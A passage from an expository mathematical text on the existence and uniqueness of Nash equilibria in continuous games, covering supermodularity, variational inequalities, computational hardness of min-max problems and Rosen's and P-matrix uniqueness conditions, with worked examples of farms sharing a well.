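Under this condition, an agent's largest best response never falls when the others' actions rise. Let f(x) be the profile of largest best responses to x. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, f has a fixed point even if it jumps. To prove this, compare profiles component by component, and let z be the least upper bound of all profiles x with x ≤ f(x), which always include the lowest profile. For each such x, x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(z), so z ≤ f(z). Applying f to both sides gives f(z) ≤ f(f(z)), so f(z) is also one of those profiles and f(z) ≤ z. Hence f(z) = z, and z is an equilibrium.

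As an example, let two offices each choose what share of their records to move to a new format, with cost

J_i = x_i − ½x_i² − x_ix_j.

This cost is concave in x_i, and its mixed second derivative is −1. Moving nothing costs 0, moving everything costs 1/2 − x_j, and anything in between costs more than the better of the two. Each office's best response therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as the other's share passes 1/2. The game has two pure equilibria, one where both offices move nothing and one where both move everything. Both offices have lower costs in the second, which agrees with a general result that the largest equilibrium is best for everyone when each agent benefits from higher actions by the others.

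There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each office moves everything or nothing with equal probability. It is fragile because if either office becomes slightly more likely to move, the other will prefer to move for certain. Vives and Vravosinos cite a 2004 result by Federico Echenique and Aaron Edlin that, in strictly supermodular games, equilibria in which at least two agents randomise are unstable under a broad class of learning processes.

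The two farms do not satisfy the condition, because the mixed derivative of each farm's cost is +1, so the more one pumps, the less the other wants to. But describing farm 2 by how much it buys from the mains changes the sign for both farms and makes the game supermodular. Vives used this reversal for Cournot duopolies, in which two firms choose quantities of the same good. It does not work with three farms, because at least two of them are always described the same way, and the mixed derivatives between those two stay at +1. Nor does it work for the chase, where the mixed derivative is −2 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2, so reversing either agent only swaps the signs.

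### Costs that jump

The next result keeps quasi-convexity and the compact, convex action sets but drops continuity. *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny, 1999) proves that a pure equilibrium exists if the game is "better-reply secure". To check this condition, take any profile x that is not an equilibrium, and any list of costs that the agents' costs approach along some sequence of profiles converging to x. The game is better-reply secure if, for every such x and list, some agent has an action that costs it strictly less than its entry in the list, even if the others deviate slightly from x.

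Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs each of them 2. Ten customers each buy one from the cheaper shop, at any price up to 10, and split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop's cost in the game is its profit with the sign reversed, and it jumps when one shop's price crosses the other's. If both charge 6, each earns 20. If both prices approach 6 with shop 1 always slightly cheaper, shop 1's profit approaches 40 and shop 2's approaches 0. In either case, shop 2 can do better by charging 5, which earns it 30 even if shop 1 shifts its price a little. A similar argument works at every pair of prices except the equilibrium, where both charge 2.

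Sion's game fails the test at the point (0, 1/2). As x_2 approaches 1/2 from above, both agents' costs approach 0, and agent 2 cannot do better. Agent 1 can do better by playing 0 if x_2 = 1/2, but not if x_2 rises slightly. Playing 1 does not help agent 1 if x_2 stays at 1/2 or falls.

Reny's survey gives two conditions that are easier to check and together are enough. Each agent must be able to get almost its current payoff even if the others deviate slightly. And whenever one agent's payoff jumps down in a limit, some other agent's must jump up, as happens when customers switch shops. Most proofs in this literature assume that there is no equilibrium and derive a contradiction. They build a map from each profile to improved actions and show that it has a fixed point, where some agent's action would have to be strictly better than itself. Nessah and Tazdaït weaken the survey's conditions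 further, to cover some games whose payoffs are not quasi-concave.

### Firms with non-convex production costs

Production costs are often non-convex, for example when a firm pays a start-up charge. Farm 1's cost is 72 − x_1(12 − s), so each farm is in effect a Cournot firm that sells its pumped water at a price of 12 − s. Suppose there are three farms, and any farm that pumps must hire a pump for 12 a day. A farm's cost then jumps when it starts pumping and falls afterwards, so it is neither continuous nor quasi-convex. If the others pump z in total, a farm's best response is to pump (12 − z)/2 when z is below about 5.07 and nothing when z is above that.

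Each farm's best response depends only on the total the others pump and never rises as that total grows. Vives and Vravosinos report that these two properties, together with a closed graph, are enough for an equilibrium, so the best response's sudden drop from about 3.5 to 0 does not rule one out. William Novshek, and separately Rodrigo Bamón and Jean Frayssé, used the idea for Cournot markets in 1985. In one equilibrium here, two farms pump 4 each and the third stays on the mains, since pumping would save it at most 4 a day before the hire charge. In another, one farm pumps 6 and the other two stay on the mains. The argument holds for a hire charge of any shape, because the charge does not depend on what the others pump.

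If production costs are smooth, another result applies. von Mouche (2025), in *On Cournot Oligopolies with a Biconcave Price Function*, restates a theorem by Christian Ewerhart. It requires the price to be a concave function of quantity after one rescales price by a power α and quantity by a power β, with 0 standing for the logarithm. Here α lies between 0 and 1, and α + β is at most 1. Firm i's production cost K_i must be increasing and satisfy

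K_i″(x_i) > (α + β)P′(s) whenever 0 ≤ x_i ≤ s and the price is positive.

Since P′ is negative, this leaves room for K_i″ to be negative when α + β is positive.

Suppose two firms, each able to make at most 6 units, sell at a price of 12 − s, where s is their total output. Each has production cost 4x − x²/4, so each extra unit is cheaper to make than the one before. The price qualifies with α = 1 and β = 0, so the condition is K_i″ > −1, which holds because K_i″ = −1/2. A firm that makes x units while its rival makes z earns (8 − z)x − ¾x². This is concave in x because the fall in price outweighs the fall in the cost of extra units. In equilibrium, both firms make 3.2 units.

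The theorem therefore relaxes convexity for only one part of a firm's total cost, and the total remains quasi-convex. If some firm has no capacity limit and the price stays positive at every output, the condition still requires every K_i to be convex, because the slope P′(s) comes arbitrarily close to zero at large outputs.

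## What differentiability adds

The basic existence theorem uses no derivatives, so checking whether a profile is an equilibrium means comparing each agent's cost there with its cost after every possible deviation. If costs are also differentiable, it is enough to check the slopes at the profile itself.

### Each agent's first-order condition

Let g_i(x) be the gradient of J_i with respect to agent i's own action at the profile x. It lists the agent's marginal costs, one for each component of its action. If the action set X_i is convex and J_i is convex and differentiable in x_i, then x_i is a best response to x_-i exactly when

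g_i(x) · (y_i − x_i) ≥ 0 for every y_i in X_i.

The left side is the rate at which agent i's cost changes as the agent starts to move from x_i towards y_i. Only one half of the proof requires the cost to be convex.

- Every best response meets the condition. If the product were negative for some y_i, a short step towards y_i would lower the cost, and the step stays inside X_i because X_i is convex.
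- Every action that meets the condition is a best response. A convex cost lies on or above its tangents, so J_i(y_i, x_-i) ≥ J_i(x_i, x_-i) + g_i(x) · (y_i − x_i) ≥ J_i(x_i, x_-i).

Differentiability makes the marginal cost a single number for each component. If pumping slightly more water costs a farm 12 a unit, then pumping slightly less saves 12 a unit. At a kink in the cost function, the two figures differ.

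### One inequality for the whole game

Stacking the agents' gradients gives the pseudo-gradient, F(x) = (g_1(x), …, g_n(x)). A profile x is a Nash equilibrium of a game with convex, differentiable costs exactly when

F(x) · (y − x) ≥ 0 for every profile y.

This variational inequality follows from adding up the agents' conditions. Conversely, choosing a y that differs from x only in agent i's action gives back agent i's condition. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016) prove the equivalence in terms of payoffs in *Learning in Games with Continuous Action Sets and Unknown Payoff Functions*. If agents can choose any real numbers, the inequality reduces to F(x) = 0, as Gadjov and Pavel (2021) note in *On the exact convergence to Nash equilibrium in hypomonotone regimes*. For the two farms, F(x) = (2x_1 + x_2 − 12, x_1 + 2x_2 − 12), which is zero at (4, 4).

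The equivalence requires each agent's action set to be independent of the others' actions. Suppose again that the farms together may pump at most 6 units, so that every division of the 6 units is an equilibrium. If y ranges over all pairs within the limit, only (3, 3) solves the variational inequality. At (5, 1), F is (−1, −5), and moving to (4, 2) gives a product of 1 − 5 = −4, which violates the inequality. Neither farm can make that move alone, because farm 2 may pump more only after farm 1 has pumped less. Rosen called the equilibria that solve the variational inequality normalized equilibria, and his definition also allows weights on the agents.

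A third form of the condition leads to another proof that an equilibrium exists. Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek (2026), in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games*, list it among the standard equivalents:

x = Π(x − F(x)),

where Π takes a point to the nearest profile that the agents can choose. If F is continuous and the action sets are compact and convex, the right side is a continuous map from the set of profiles to itself. Brouwer's theorem, the version of Kakutani's theorem for maps with a single value, then guarantees a fixed point. That much holds for costs of any shape. Convexity comes in only at the end, to show that the fixed point is an equilibrium.

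Applying the map repeatedly does not always lead to the fixed point. Starting from (3, 3), the farms move to (6, 6), then to (0, 0), then back to (6, 6), and keep alternating between those two points. If the map subtracts F(x)/4 instead of F(x), the farms move from 3 units each to 3.75, then to about 3.94, and approach 4.

Smaller steps do not always bring agents to an equilibrium. Gadjov and Pavel take the costs J_1 = x_1x_2 and J_2 = −x_1x_2, with no limits on the actions, so that F(x) = (x_2, −x_1) and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If both agents continuously move down the slopes of their own costs, they circle around (0, 0) and never get closer. Strict monotonicity of F would rule this out. For games without it, Gadjov and Pavel have each agent also keep a lagging average of its own past actions and add a pull towards that average. When agents can observe one another's actions, this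 brings them to an equilibrium whenever F is monotone, whatever the strength of the pull.

### Equal marginal costs

For a user who divides a fixed demand d_i over several resources, the first-order condition becomes a rule about marginal costs. User i puts x_ie on resource e, and μ_ie stands for its marginal cost there (the unit cost plus x_ie times the slope of the unit cost). The user's amounts cannot be negative and must add up to d_i. The standard method for such constraints is to attach a number, a Lagrange multiplier, to the demand constraint. The user's division is a best response exactly when some number λ_i satisfies

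μ_ie = λ_i on every resource it uses, and μ_ie ≥ λ_i on every resource it leaves unused.

If a resource in use had a higher marginal cost than another, moving a little demand to the other would lower the player's total cost. Conversely, suppose the rule holds and let y_i be any other division of the demand. The sum of μ_ie(y_ie − x_ie) over all resources is at least λ_i times the sum of (y_ie − x_ie), because wherever μ_ie exceeds λ_i, x_ie is 0 and y_ie cannot be smaller. Both divisions add up to d_i, so the second sum is zero.

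The multiplier λ_i is the rate at which user i's bill rises with its demand when everyone else's use is fixed. Suppose farm 2 needs only 2 units of water instead of 6. Farm 1 then pumps 5 units and buys 1 from the mains, while farm 2 pumps its whole demand, so the load on the well is 7. Farm 1's marginal cost at the well is 7 + 5 = 12, which equals the price of the mains. Farm 2's is 7 + 2 = 9, so it buys nothing from the mains. The two farms face the same prices, but λ_1 is 12 and λ_2 is 9. Farm 1 uses both sources even though the well costs 7 a unit and the mains 12.

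With extra constraints, the resources a user draws on need not have equal marginal costs. If each farm needs 6 units but its pipe from the well carries at most 3, both farms pump 3 and buy 3. The marginal cost of well water is then 9 and that of mains water 12, but neither farm can shift more demand to the well. Harks treats users with limits on how much demand they may place on groups of resources, so moving demand from one resource to another may require changing other amounts too. The general test is that no feasible change, across any number of resources, lowers the user's bill to first order.

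### A kink gives each agent its own slope

Removing differentiability while keeping strict convexity can turn one equilibrium into infinitely many. Let two agents each choose a number from 0 to 1, with costs

J_1 = |x_1 − x_2| + x_1²/4 and J_2 = |x_1 − x_2| + x_2²/4.

Suppose two agents each choose a number in [0, 1], and agent i's cost is J_i = |x_1 − x_2| + x_i²/4. The squared term makes each cost strictly convex in the agent's own action. If x_2 = t, the slope of J_1 in x_1 is −1 + x_1/2 below t, which is at most −1/2, and 1 + x_1/2 above t, which is at least 1. Agent 1's only best response is therefore t. The same holds for agent 2, so every profile (t, t) is an equilibrium. Each agent's cost is 1/4 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), but neither agent can lower its cost by moving away from (1, 1) on its own.

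Now consider the function

P(x_1, x_2) = |x_1 − x_2| + (x_1² + x_2²)/4.

P is a potential function, meaning that when one agent moves, P changes by exactly as much as that agent's own cost. P is convex in both numbers together and has a single minimum, at (0, 0). If P were differentiable, F would be its gradient, the variational inequality would be the first-order condition for minimising P, and (0, 0) would be the only equilibrium.

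This link fails at the kink. The function |x_1 − t| has no derivative at x_1 = t, but any line through the kink with a slope between −1 and 1 stays on or below the graph, and these slopes (subgradients) replace the derivative in the first-order condition. Agent 1 needs a slope a in this range with a + t/2 = 0, and agent 2 needs a slope b in this range with b + t/2 = 0. When |t| ≤ 2, a = b = −t/2 satisfies both conditions. Minimising P also requires the two slopes to belong to the same supporting plane. Raising x_1 and raising x_2 change the gap x_1 − x_2 in opposite directions, so that plane has slope a in x_1 and −a in x_2. Both a and −a must then equal −t/2, which forces t = 0. The game does not require b = −a, because each agent's condition involves only its own slope.

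Rounding the kink ties them together again. Replace |x_1 − x_2| by √((x_1 − x_2)² + ε²) for some small positive ε. The agents' slopes from this term are now always opposite, and both are zero when x_1 = x_2, so at (t, t) each agent is left with the slope t/2 and prefers a lower number. To check every other profile at once, put y = (0, 0) into the variational inequality. Its left side becomes

−(x_1 − x_2)²/√((x_1 − x_2)² + ε²) − (x_1² + x_2²)/2,

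which is negative unless both numbers are 0. Only (0, 0) survives, however small ε is.

That unique equilibrium may be a poor forecast. With ε = 0.01, an agent at (1, 1) can save only about 0.0013 by moving to its best response, which is about 0.994. If the agents take turns replying, the numbers they choose take about 130 replies to fall to a half. Rounding a kink merely to get a derivative gives a single prediction that the original costs did not imply.

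Bramoullé and Ghiglino find the same pattern in a model of social comparison. In *Status Consumption in Networks*, people with different incomes compare their spending on a status good with their neighbours' average and are averse to falling below it. If this aversion is large relative to the differences in income, there is a continuum of equilibria in which everyone consumes the same amount of the status good. Otherwise there is only one equilibrium. The two-agent game behaves similarly if the agents may choose any numbers and the squares become (x_i − a_i)²/4, so that each agent has its own target a_i. It is then an equilibrium for both agents to choose the same number if that number is within 2 of both targets. If the targets are more than 4 apart, no such number exists, and in the only equilibrium each agent chooses the number 2 away from its own target, toward the other's.

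### First-order points without convexity

When costs are smooth but not convex, every equilibrium still solves the variational inequality, though a solution need not be an equilibrium. In the chase, where agent 1 has cost (x_1 − x_2)² and agent 2 has cost −(x_1 − x_2)², both components of F equal 2(x_1 − x_2). The solutions are exactly the profiles with x_1 = x_2. At each of them agent 2's cost is 0, its highest possible value, so agent 2 is playing its worst response and the profile is not an equilibrium.

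Kosohorská and colleagues define two weaker kinds of equilibrium for such games. A local Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no agent can gain by moving less than some distance δ. A first-order Nash equilibrium is any solution of the variational inequality. Every Nash equilibrium is local, and every local equilibrium is first-order. If costs are convex in each agent's own action, all three are the same. First-order equilibria exist when F is continuous and the action sets are compact and convex, by the argument from Brouwer's theorem. Local equilibria need not exist, and Kosohorská and colleagues' example is the chase with the agents' roles swapped.

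*On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "local Nash equilibrium" more loosely. It allows an agent to save up to ε by moving at most δ, and reports that such equilibria exist when ε is at least of the order of δ². They exist because, if an agent's slope changes at a rate of at most L, moving a distance δ from a first-order point saves it at most Lδ²/2. In the chase, L is 2 and agent 2 saves exactly δ² by moving a distance δ away from agent 1, so the profiles with x_1 = x_2 pass this test when ε is at least δ².

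The order of moves also matters. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, a 2019 workshop abstract, points out that most earlier definitions assume simultaneous moves, while most applications in machine learning are sequential. If agent 1 has to commit first in the chase, it does best to stand at 1/2, and agent 2 then goes to either end. This solves the sequential game, although the simultaneous game does not have even a local equilibrium.

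### Non-concave games

Cai and colleagues take the name "non-concave games" from a 2022 essay by Constantinos Daskalakis, who asked which solutions of such games are meaningful, always exist and are feasible to compute. Their motive is the training of neural networks. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces artificial samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each player chooses its network's weights, and its cost is generally not convex in those weights. The table summarizes the state of knowledge as Cai and colleagues described it in 2024.

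| Solution | Always exists? | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No | NP-hard |
| Mixed equilibrium | Yes | NP-hard |
| Strict local equilibrium | No | NP-hard |
| First-order equilibrium | Yes | PPAD-hard |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and few researchers expect a fast general method for solving one. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, the task is to start at one end of a line in a huge network of one-way lines and loops, and find any other endpoint in the network. Following the line would work, but it may be too long to follow in practice. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game with finitely many options is as hard as any problem in PPAD.

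Much of the research concerns two agents with exactly opposed interests, where one minimises a function and the other maximises it. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis showed in 2021 that first-order points are PPAD-hard to find if one agent's choices limit the other's. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves the same for agents who choose independently. Hardness proofs for other games make one agent imitate the other, which is difficult when interests are opposed because the imitated agent gains by moving away from its imitator. The new proof instead combines two PPAD-hard problems, so that whenever the part of the game that encodes one problem fails, the failure gives a solution to the other.

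Their result assumes that no fast method exists for all PPAD problems. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for methods that learn about f only from its value and slope at points they choose. The number of points such a method must try can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even if the accuracy required is modest.

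Minimising a single non-convex function is much easier in this respect. Gradient descent finds a point that satisfies the first-order condition to within ε in about 1/ε² steps, because each step before then lowers the function by at least a fixed amount and the function is bounded below. When one agent minimises f and another maximises it, no such quantity need fall at each step, and play can cycle. If f is concave in the maximising agent's variables, so that only the minimising agent's problem is non-convex, some methods can again find approximate first-order points in time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of variables.

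*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty remains even when f is quadratic, contains no squares and has each variable in at most three terms. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where each agent chooses a single number. Even there, any deterministic method may need a number of queries proportional to 1/√ε, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy can require ten times as many queries. The paper also proves the problem hard for CLS, a class inside PPAD that contains the search for first-order points of a single function.

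The quadratic result also matters for convex games. A quadratic function without squared terms is linear in each variable separately. If a different agent controls each variable and the agents form two opposed teams, every agent's cost is convex in its own action, so the first-order points are exactly the equilibria. They are still PPAD-hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for two teams of two agents. Harks cites a similar result by Klimm and Warode for network users who split their traffic among routes, when each user has its own linear unit costs.

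### Methods that still work

Kosohorská and colleagues adapt STON'R, an algorithm Daskalakis and others designed for two opposed agents, to any number of agents with smooth costs. It starts with every variable at 0 and deals with them one at a time. A variable is settled if its slope is zero, or if it is at an end of its range and its slope doesn't favor moving back inside. While adjusting a new variable, the algorithm keeps the earlier ones settled, though it sometimes has to release one. Under mild technical assumptions it reaches a first-order equilibrium, but the hardness results rule out a general guarantee that it does so quickly. The equilibrium can also be a bad one. In the chase, the algorithm stops at its starting point, (0, 0), where agent 2 does as badly as it can.

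Cai and colleagues instead look for a distribution over whole profiles, so the agents' actions may be correlated. The distribution is a Φ-equilibrium if no agent can lower its expected cost by applying a rule from a given set Φ to the action drawn for it. When Φ is finite, they give a learning method that gets as close to a Φ-equilibrium as desired in reasonable time. If every rule shifts the action by at most δ in a fixed direction, ordinary gradient descent by every agent is enough, provided gains of order δ² are acceptable. Finding a distribution that limits gains to much less than this for all local changes is NP-hard, even with a single agent. In the chase, agent 2 gains only δ² by stepping away, so a distribution that always puts both agents at the same point meets the standard for shifts. The later *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues,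 2025) returns to convex games and shows that unmodified gradient descent leads to a stricter form of correlated play than earlier theory had guaranteed.

Games with a potential function allow stronger results, because their first-order points are those of a single function. *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (2026) studies very many agents whose payoffs come from a potential and whose learning increases it. Without concavity, play still converges to the set of equilibria, but an equilibrium is stable only if it is a local maximum of the potential, and play may settle at one that is not the highest. In *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games*, Krishnan K.S., Malfoy and colleagues (2026) study agents who weigh gains and losses differently, as people do in prospect theory, which makes the payoffs non-concave. They rule out settling at a lower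 maximum by assuming a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which roughly requires the potential to have a large slope wherever it is far below its maximum. Their algorithm repeatedly maximises a simpler function that lies below the potential and touches it at the current profile, and it converges to an equilibrium at which the potential is highest.

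## When the equilibrium is unique

Strictly convex costs leave each agent with one best response, but they do not guarantee a single equilibrium: when two agents each wanted to match the other's number, every pair of equal numbers was one. How many equilibria there are can depend on how strongly the agents affect one another. Let two agents each choose a number from 0 to 1, and let agent i, who faces agent j, have the cost

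J_i = x_i²/2 + b x_i x_j − x_i.

Each unit of the other agent's action adds b to agent i's marginal cost. The second derivative of agent i's cost in x_i is 1 for every b, so the cost is strictly convex in the agent's own action. Agent i's best response is 1 − b x_j, or the nearest endpoint of the range if that value falls outside it.

With b = 1/2, every best response lies between 1/2 and 1, so an equilibrium must solve x_1 = 1 − x_2/2 and x_2 = 1 − x_1/2. The only solution is (2/3, 2/3). With b = 2 there are three equilibria: (1/3, 1/3), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first is an equilibrium because 1 − 2 × 1/3 = 1/3. At (1, 0), agent 2's best response would be 1 − 2 = −1 if negative actions were allowed, so it is 0. The same argument with the agents swapped gives (0, 1). Agent 1's cost is −1/2 at (1, 0), −1/18 at (1/3, 1/3) and 0 at (0, 1), so the agents' costs depend on which equilibrium they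 reach.

Every b above 1, not just 2, gives three equilibria of this kind, and at b = 1 every pair of numbers that add up to 1 is an equilibrium.

### Rosen's condition

Rosen's 1965 paper supplies a condition that does rule out a second equilibrium. In terms of costs, a game satisfies diagonal strict convexity if there are fixed positive weights r_1, …, r_n such that, for any two different profiles x and y,

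r_1 (g_1(x) − g_1(y)) · (x_1 − y_1) + … + r_n (g_n(x) − g_n(y)) · (x_n − y_n) > 0,

where g_i is again the gradient of agent i's cost in its own action. To see why this gives uniqueness, suppose that x and y are both equilibria. Test agent i's first-order condition at x against the action y_i, and its condition at y against x_i:

g_i(x) · (y_i − x_i) ≥ 0 and g_i(y) · (x_i − y_i) ≥ 0.

Adding the two gives

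(g_i(x) − g_i(y)) · (x_i − y_i) ≤ 0.

This holds for every agent, so the weighted sum over all agents is also at most zero. Rosen's condition makes that sum positive unless x = y, so there cannot be two different equilibria.

The condition implies that each J_i is strictly convex in x_i, as Mertikopoulos and Zhou point out. If x and y differ only in agent i's action, the condition reduces to a single term, and the sign of that term gives strict convexity. An equilibrium therefore exists when the action sets are compact. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, note that the uniqueness proof also works on unbounded sets if an equilibrium exists. On such sets there may be none. For example, a single agent with cost e^(−x) on the real line meets the condition but has no best action.

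If all the weights are 1, the condition is strict monotonicity of the pseudo-gradient F. Mertikopoulos and Zhou state Rosen's theorem in that form, and *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) also defines diagonal strict concavity without weights. A game can fail this unweighted condition and still satisfy Rosen's original condition with other weights.

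When agents share a limit on their actions, Rosen's theorem guarantees a unique normalized equilibrium for each suitable choice of weights, but different weights can give different equilibria. For the two farms that may pump at most 6 units together, equal weights give (3, 3), as before, and weights of 2 and 1 give (4, 2).

### The derivative test and the weights

Checking every pair of profiles is laborious, so most authors check derivatives instead. The Jacobian of F is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of agent i's marginal cost with respect to agent j's action. Rosen's test is to multiply each agent's rows by that agent's weight and check that the resulting matrix M satisfies z · Mz > 0 for every non-zero z, at every profile. This implies Rosen's condition because the sum in that condition is the average of z · Mz along the line from y to x, with z = x − y.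 *The Game of Marginal Utilities*, in which players divide their resources among projects, proves uniqueness in this way, with equal weights.

In the opening example, the Jacobian has 1 on the diagonal and b off it, so that

z · Mz = z_1² + z_2² + 2b z_1z_2.

This is positive for every non-zero z exactly when |b| is below 1. When b = 2, the vector (1, −1) gives −2. The equilibrium can still be unique when this test fails. When b = −2, each agent wants to play 1 + 2x_j, which is never below 1, so (1, 1) is the only equilibrium.

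The weights matter when influence is lopsided. Suppose that agent 2's action affects agent 1 but not the other way round:

J_1 = x_1²/2 + 4x_1x_2 − x_1 and J_2 = x_2²/2 − x_2.

Agent 2 plays 1 regardless, and agent 1 replies with 0, so there is plainly one equilibrium. With equal weights, z · Mz is z_1² + 4z_1z_2 + z_2², which is −2 at (1, −1). If agent 2's weight is 5, it becomes

z_1² + 4z_1z_2 + 5z_2² = (z_1 + 2z_2)² + z_2²,

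which is positive. Any weight above 4 would do. Multiplying an agent's cost by a positive number, as when one converts euros to cents, changes none of its best responses, and the weights remove the effect of such arbitrary units from the test.

An oligopoly in Mertikopoulos and Zhou's paper shows how much this can matter. Several firms sell at the price a − (β_1x_1 + … + β_nx_n), where β_i measures how far firm i's output depresses the price. They observe that the derivative test need not hold if the β_i differ. With two firms, it fails when one β is more than about 14 times the other. But that is a failure of equal weights only. If each firm's weight is its own β_i, then

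z · Mz = (β_1z_1 + … + β_nz_n)² + β_1²z_1² + … + β_n²z_n²,

which is always positive, so the equilibrium is unique whatever the β_i.

When two agents each choose a single number and the Jacobian is constant, with 1s on the diagonal and a and c off it, suitable weights exist exactly when the determinant, 1 − ac, is positive. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) relates the search for weights to diagonal stability, a property from matrix theory. With three agents, the determinant is no longer enough to tell whether weights exist.

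### Three agents in a ring

Let three agents choose numbers from 0 to 1, with costs

J_i = x_i²/2 + 3x_ix_(i+1) − x_i,

where agent 3's successor is agent 1. The Jacobian has rows (1, 3, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (3, 0, 1). At (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) all three marginal costs are zero, so this is an equilibrium.

It is also the only one, although no weights satisfy Rosen's condition. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are 4 and −1/2 ± 2.6i (rounded). Suppose that some weights did work, and let R be the diagonal matrix that holds them. For an eigenvector v of the Jacobian A with eigenvalue λ, and its complex conjugate v̄,

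v̄ · RAv = λ (v̄ · Rv).

If Rosen's test were satisfied, the real part of the left side would be positive. Since v̄ · Rv is positive, every eigenvalue would then have a positive real part. Two of them do not, so the test fails.

The proof of uniqueness uses something that Rosen's argument throws away. For two equilibria x and y, the inequality (F_i(x) − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i) ≤ 0 holds for each agent separately, before any summing. One agent who violates it is enough for a contradiction. In the ring, with z = x − y, the inequality reads

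z_i (z_i + 3z_(i+1)) ≤ 0.

If z_i is not zero, z_(i+1) must have the opposite sign. Three such reversals bring us back to z_i with its sign reversed, which is impossible. So every z_i is zero.

This works because the Jacobian is a P-matrix, meaning that all its principal minors are positive. A principal minor is the determinant of the matrix restricted to the rows and columns of some of the agents. For the ring, each single agent gives 1, each pair gives 1, and all three together give 1 + 27 = 28. *Inference from Auction Prices* (Hartline, Johnsen and colleagues, 2019) builds on a 1965 theorem of David Gale and Hukukane Nikaidô, which says that a continuously differentiable map on a product of closed intervals is one-to-one if its Jacobian is a P-matrix everywhere. F can then be zero at only one profile. The same theory shows that for any two different profiles x and y, some agent i has (F_i(x)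 − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i) > 0, which also rules out a second equilibrium at the edges.

Every matrix that passes Rosen's test is a P-matrix. This follows because, as Hartline and colleagues note, positive definite matrices are P-matrices, and multiplying the rows of a P-matrix by positive numbers gives another P-matrix. When each agent chooses a single number, the P-matrix condition is therefore weaker than Rosen's, and checking it doesn't require finding weights.

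With a fourth agent in the ring, the equilibrium is no longer unique. The determinant becomes 1 − 81 = −80, signs can alternate all the way around the ring, and (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) are equilibria as well as (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

Hartline and colleagues use the theorem to work out what an item is worth to each bidder in an auction from only the prices the bidders pay. They construct an artificial game whose equilibrium is the list of values. If a single item goes to bidders with probabilities proportional to increasing functions of their values, the Jacobian is a P-matrix apart from harmless zeros at the edges, and the values can be recovered. If the seller serves whole groups at once, it may be impossible to recover them. In one example with two groups of four and a ninth bidder, everyone in one group values the item at about 0.375 and everyone in the other at about 2.125, but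 all eight pay the same price, so the prices do not reveal which group is which.

When actions have several components, researchers often use a smaller table with one row per agent. Its diagonal entry for agent i is the least curvature of J_i in i's own action. The entry in column j is minus the largest effect agent j can have on agent i's marginal costs. *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games* (2025) proves that the equilibrium is unique if this table is a P-matrix. The condition is convenient, but it does not account for the direction of each influence. The ring's table has determinant 1 − 27 = −26, so it is not a P-matrix.

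### Best responses that draw together

A map is a contraction if, for some fixed q < 1, it takes any two points to points at most q times as far apart. If the map from profiles to best responses is a contraction, there is at most one equilibrium. Each equilibrium is its own image under this map, so the distance between any two equilibria is at most q times itself, and hence zero.

When each agent chooses a number from a closed interval, the slope of agent i's best response with respect to x_j is minus the mixed second derivative of J_i divided by the second derivative of J_i in x_i. The best-response map is therefore a contraction if, everywhere, each agent's own second derivative exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its mixed second derivatives by a fixed factor. The opening example meets this condition when |b| < 1. The game with one-sided influence does not, because agent 1's best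 response can move four times as far as agent 2 does. Its map is still a contraction if distances in x_1 are given an eighth of the weight of distances in x_2.

This route also shows how agents could reach the equilibrium. In the opening example with b = 1/2, agents who start at 0 and repeatedly reply to each other's last action play 1, then 1/2, then 3/4, then 5/8, halving their distance from 2/3 each time. According to *Multi-Scale Games* (2021), the one-row-per-agent table also guarantees this kind of convergence.

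Contraction asks for more than uniqueness needs. Let three farms share the well, each needing 6 units a day, with everything else as before. Each farm's best response is half of what remains after subtracting the others' pumping from 12. If all three start at 0, they all pump 6 the next day, then 0, then 6, and so on for ever. Yet the Jacobian has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, and

z · Mz = (z_1 + z_2 + z_3)² + z_1² + z_2² + z_3²

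is always positive. So there is one equilibrium, where each farm pumps 3. The same formula works for any number of farms.

Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, find the same split in games where each agent reacts to a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions. All the conditions they compare on the matrix of influences guarantee a unique equilibrium, but only those that bound the overall size of the influences also guarantee that simultaneous best responses converge. The farms satisfy the condition on the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which is the least restrictive when influence is symmetric but does not guarantee convergence.

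### A strictly convex potential

If F is the gradient of a convex potential P, the equilibria are the points that minimize P, and if P is strictly convex there can be only one. This argument requires agent j's effect on agent i's marginal cost to equal agent i's effect on agent j's marginal cost. The ring and the game with one-sided influence lack this symmetry. The argument also requires differentiable costs. The two agents whose costs had a kink at x_1 = x_2 shared a strictly convex potential and still had infinitely many equilibria.

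The opening example has the potential

P = (x_1² + x_2²)/2 + b x_1x_2 − x_1 − x_2,

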